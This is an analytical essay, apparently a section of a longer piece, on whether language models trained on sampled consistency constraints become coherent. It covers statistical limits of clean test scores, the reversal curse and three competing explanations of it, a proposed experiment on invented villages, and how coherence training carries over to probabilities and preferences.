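Suppose a developer trains a system on sampled constraints, and the system then passes all 3,000 held-out checks, which are consistency tests not used in training. The developer can use statistics to estimate how many violations may remain among constraints of the kinds tested. For other kinds, the developer needs a theory of how the system generalizes, and the experiments on reversal and negation support at least three such theories.

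### What a clean test score guarantees

If the developer drew the checks at random from a large pool, a system that failed 0.1 percent of the checks in the pool would pass all 3,000 with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. If the system passes them all, the developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the system's true failure rate is below about 0.1 percent.

That rate is low, but 1,000 propositions form 166 million triples, so it still allows about 166,000 violations. Ten times as many clean checks would allow about 16,600. To be 95 percent confident that there are no violations, the developer would have to check 95 percent of the triples, because a smaller random sample would miss a single violation more than 5 percent of the time.

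The limit applies only to constraints that the developer could have drawn. If the 3,000 checks cover ten kinds of constraint equally, there are 300 of each, and the limit for any one kind rises to about 1 percent. The test sets no limit for an eleventh kind that the checks don't cover.

Real benchmarks also depart from random sampling. Paleka and colleagues published one that uses 900 generated questions about events up to 2028 to make 3,000 checks on forecasts. Many checks share a question, so they provide less information than 3,000 independent ones would. The models they tested were also far from passing every check. On questions about nearer events, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 18 to 66 percent of checks, depending on the constraint and the source of the questions.

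A low average violation rate offers little protection against someone looking for violations. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a trader who tries triples at random needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find one. A trader who focuses on combinations that the developer rarely or never sampled, such as those linking distant topics, may need far fewer.

### Consistent parts, inconsistent whole

As in the example of the three voters, a system can pass every check on pairs of beliefs and still be incoherent, even if it is certain of nothing. With only two possible votes, at most two of the three pairs can disagree, so coherent probabilities for "Ann and Bob voted differently", "Bob and Cal voted differently" and "Ann and Cal voted differently" add up to at most 2. Suppose a system gives each statement a probability of 0.9. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, since both statements can be true,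 but the three probabilities add up to 2.7. A trader who sells the system a bet on each statement for 0.90, with a payout of 1.00 if the statement is true, collects 2.70 and pays out at most 2.00.

Checking larger groups does not remove the problem. Suppose 101 people sit in a circle after a yes-or-no vote, and the system is certain that each person voted differently from the person on their left. Any 100 of these beliefs can be true together, so a program that checked every group of up to 100 would find nothing wrong. But all 101 cannot be true, because 101 is an odd number. If the program also checked the system's answers about whether people who are not neighbors voted the same way, it would find a contradiction in at least one group of three people. Adding more constraints therefore won't help unless the sample includes the right questions.

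Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose a system gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.59, 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83 to five phrasings of one question. Paleka and colleagues would count each phrasing as consistent with the next, because a trader's guaranteed profit from each pair is below their threshold of 0.01. But a trader could make a guaranteed profit of 0.13 from the first and last phrasings.

Any test of coherence has to tolerate some error. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies four inequalities to conditional probabilities estimated for several models, with a tolerance of only 10⁻⁸. No model satisfied all four in more than 0.206 percent of cases in any domain. With that tolerance, an error of one in a million counts as a failure, so the low rate is weak evidence of how large the violations were.

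### The coverage view

A model may learn little beyond the forms of a statement it was trained on, which would explain the experiments on facts. If so, a developer would have to train for coherence on each form separately. Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a "basic inability to generalize beyond the training data". They suggest that the gradient is "myopic", because training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B from A, whether or not it will later have to predict A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* also fits this view. Its masked models reversed facts only when training made them predict the missing name, and they seemed to store the two directions separately.

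In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether extra training on one body of facts helps a model with another. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of documents. Each set contained 7,140 documents describing 350 invented categories. For one set only, they added inferences that a language model had generated from the documents. They also trained Gemini further on questions about that set, rewarding correct answers.

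Training on the generated inferences improved the model's answers to strict reversals in the set the inferences covered. A reversal is strict if no other facts in the training data lead to the answer. On the second set, the model did no better than one trained without the inferences. Chaudhry and colleagues think even the improvement on the first set probably came from test questions appearing in the generated text.

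Some models answered reversed questions that their training data did not contain, in experiments with Ma and colleagues' identity bridge and with Kim and colleagues' invented families. These results count against the coverage view, on which models learn only the forms in their training data.

A defender of the coverage view can reply that each success required unusual training conditions, such as extra sentences about every couple or very strong weight decay. The view therefore describes ordinary fine-tuning better than it describes what networks can learn.

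### The threshold view

According to Zhu and colleagues, a model can learn the rule itself if it sees enough varied examples. They suggest that with few examples, it relies on which words occur together, and that beyond some threshold a reusable rule explains the data better. A developer would then need to train the model once for each rule instead of once for each fact. The number of examples required would vary, since "grandfather" needed far more family trees than "son". Zhu and colleagues did not test hierarchies, interactions between several rules, or antisymmetry (if A is B's father, B cannot be A's father). They warn that such properties may have different thresholds and fail in different ways.

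Learning general rules could take far fewer examples than training on every case. Suppose, for illustration, that a system needs 10,000 varied examples to learn each of 50 rules. Half a million examples would then be enough, compared with 166 million triples for a single rule over 1,000 propositions.

However, the sudden improvement occurred when the fact was in the prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which had to recall facts from their weights, failed even after training on facts about 50,000 people in both directions.

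Supporters can answer that the number of examples is only one condition. Varied descriptions and strong weight decay also mattered in the successful experiments, and Allen-Zhu and Li's training may have lacked something similar. But this reply makes the view hard to refute, because anyone can explain a failure by saying that training had not yet reached the threshold. Developers need to know in advance how many examples a new rule requires and what kind of variety those examples need, which nobody can yet tell them.

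### The order view

The remaining explanation is that the reversal curse is a by-product of predicting text from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* describes the signal in next-token training as "intrinsically directional". Zhu and colleagues hold both this view and the threshold view, and blame order bias for their models' failures on reversed questions. Wang and Sun also blame the network's design, but they point to how transformers represent concepts rather than to word order.

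If these researchers are right, the reversal curse may be weak evidence about coherence in general. It might be weakest for a system that reasons in context, because models can usually reverse a fact in the prompt. This inference about reasoning in context goes beyond the papers' claims.

Word order cannot explain models' trouble with negation, which persists even when the prompt contains all the information they need. Gu and Chen also found that prompting models to reason step by step had little effect on their consistency, although GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning helped a lot with nested negations.

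Probabilities raise a similar difficulty. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two systems that sort short texts into categories and give each category a probability. Joy put 2,500 questions and requests to each system in several ways. One prompt asked for a broad category, such as banking, and another for a specific one, such as a particular banking request. The probability of a broad category should equal the sum of the probabilities of the specific categories in it.

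The probabilities in each answer summed to 1, but the two answers disagreed. Joy measured how much probability would have to move between broad categories to make the two answers match. Across three datasets, the average ranged from 0.219 to 0.349 for Jev, a commercial system, and from 0.424 to 0.689 for Laya, an open model. Laya is based on ModernBERT, a successor to BERT that reads text in both directions, so left-to-right prediction cannot explain its inconsistency.

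Part of Laya's inconsistency may come from an adjustment that makes its answers more confident when there are more options. If one option scores 2 points higher than another, the odds between them are about 7 to 1 in a list of ten options but 55 to 1 in a list of eleven. The adjustment can't explain all of the inconsistency, because in one dataset it was the same for the question with 18 broad categories and the question with 60 specific ones, and the average disagreement was still at least 0.424.

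An advocate of the order view could reply that Laya answers without written reasoning, and that a system that reasons would do better. Chaudhry and colleagues provide some support for this. They also trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to think before answering, first on ten questions with reasoning written by a stronger model, then through reinforcement learning on 974 questions, with rewards for correct answers. All of these questions were about the first set of invented categories.

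The model did about as well on the second set, whose documents it had read but never practiced on. So learning to reason carried over to new facts, whereas the generated inferences had not. Learning to reason helped most with questions the model could answer by combining several facts. On some of these, including syllogisms from the first set, the model did about as well as one that had all the documents in its prompt. Both sets tested the same kinds of inference, however, so this was instance transfer, not rule transfer.

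Strict reversals remained difficult. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model on Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities, then asked it which of them was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and more than a dozen others, and rejected each one after recalling that person's description. This method never requires the model to go from a description to a name, but the model does have to come up with the right person. Although there were only 120 celebrities and the model had been trained to produce their names at random, it still did much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt.

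Reasoning therefore reduces the effects of word order without removing them. If a system must answer quickly, a developer could train its fast answers to match slower, reasoned ones, but only on a sample of questions, and would again need to find out what the system had learned about the rest.

### What each view predicts

The papers behind these views are about facts and relations, so their predictions for coherence training are inferences.

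| Change | Coverage view | Threshold view | Order view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of constraint | Violations continue, except in the instances added to training | Violations continue until there are enough varied examples, then fall on new instances too | Reversal gives no reason to expect violations unless the constraint requires recall against the trained order |
| More data | Improvement in proportion to the instances covered | Little improvement, then a sudden one | Little improvement unless the data includes both orders |
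| More reasoning | Helps when the answer follows from facts the model can recall in their trained form | Helps once the model has learned the rule | Removes most failures once the relevant facts are in context |

The coverage view is the most discouraging for a developer. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* presents a loss that can express any logical constraint, such as the rule that all flowers are mortal. But someone has to write the rule down and, if the coverage view is right, also apply it to daffodils, roses and every other flower.

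If the threshold view is right, small pilot studies could mislead developers. A constraint that shows no improvement after 2,000 examples might improve a great deal after 10,000, as reversal in context did in Zhu and colleagues' networks. The coverage and order views give no reason to expect such a jump.

ArbitrageForecaster's failure to improve reliably on other checks fits the coverage view, but it is weak evidence because the program never trained the model.

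### An experiment that would separate the views

To decide between them, researchers could add a new kind of constraint for some facts and test it on others. They might train networks from scratch on texts about 100,000 invented villages, with enough information to work out how likely each village is to have events such as a flood or a failed harvest. Because the researchers would know every correct probability, they could tell if a network became more consistent by giving worse answers.

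All the networks would train on the negation and paraphrase constraints for every village. Separate networks would also train on examples of a new constraint, P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y), for 0, 1, 10 or 50 percent of the villages. A network cannot satisfy this constraint by always outputting 0.5. The researchers would test each network only on villages for which its training data included no examples of the new constraint.

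Each check would have three questions, one for each probability in the constraint. In half the checks, all three would name the village. In the other half, one question would instead call it "the village founded by Orla Finch". The training texts always put the village's name before the founder's, and a network that could not recall the village from its founder would tend to give an answer to this question that did not fit the other two.

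On the coverage view, the violation rate should be about the same whether the network has seen examples for none of the villages or for half of them. On the threshold view, the rate should stay high at first and then drop sharply. On the order view, violations should occur mostly in the checks that mention the founder, and they should become rarer if the researchers use masked training or let the network write out the facts it has learned about each village before answering.

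The researchers should also vary the number of other constraints in the training data. If networks trained on nine other kinds of constraint satisfied the new one without any examples, while networks trained on only two did not, that would be rule transfer, which neither the coverage view nor the threshold view predicts. It would be the best result for a developer, because a varied sample could then protect against violations of constraints that nobody thought to include. Kim and colleagues' networks sometimes succeeded or failed depending only on the random seed, so each condition would need several runs.

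### From facts to probabilities and preferences

Even a clear explanation of the reversal curse might not apply to coherence training, because ordinary next-token training never compares a model's answers to two questions, while a consistency loss does. Results on reversal may therefore understate what such a loss can achieve.

The tasks also differ. To reverse a fact, a model must recall one name out of many, and a similar name is still wrong. A forecaster gives a number, so its inconsistency can be small. It can also base its answer on what the question says, so it may depend less on recalling a particular fact.

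Another difference is that a reversed fact has a known correct answer. When a system gives 0.7 to X and 0.6 to "not X", however, the constraint implies that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't determine which to change. Lowering either the first to 0.4 or the second to 0.3 would restore coherence.

Joy's results show how much this choice can matter. He calculated a second probability for each specific category by multiplying the probability of its broad category by its probability within that broad category. On a set of customer requests, choosing the category with the highest calculated probability lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points compared with its direct answers, but raised Laya's by 21.3 points. Training both systems to give direct answers that match the calculated ones would make them more consistent, but it would probably make Jev less accurate.

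Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. When a well-calibrated system is 80 percent confident, it is right about 80 percent of the time. On another set of requests, the calculated probabilities raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 5 to 12 points.

The analogy is weakest for preferences. Paleka and colleagues point out that a decision-maker with circular preferences can be exploited like an inconsistent forecaster. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original drink. As with the three votes, any two of these preferences are compatible, and the conflict appears only with all three.

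Reversing any one of the three preferences would remove the circle, and no fact about the world determines which one to reverse. Being indifferent between all three drinks would remove it too, much as answering 0.5 to everything passes many checks on probabilities. Training a system to have coherent preferences could therefore change its preferences in ways the developer did not choose. The experiments on reversal, negation and chained facts did not involve preferences, so they provide no direct evidence about which changes such training would make.
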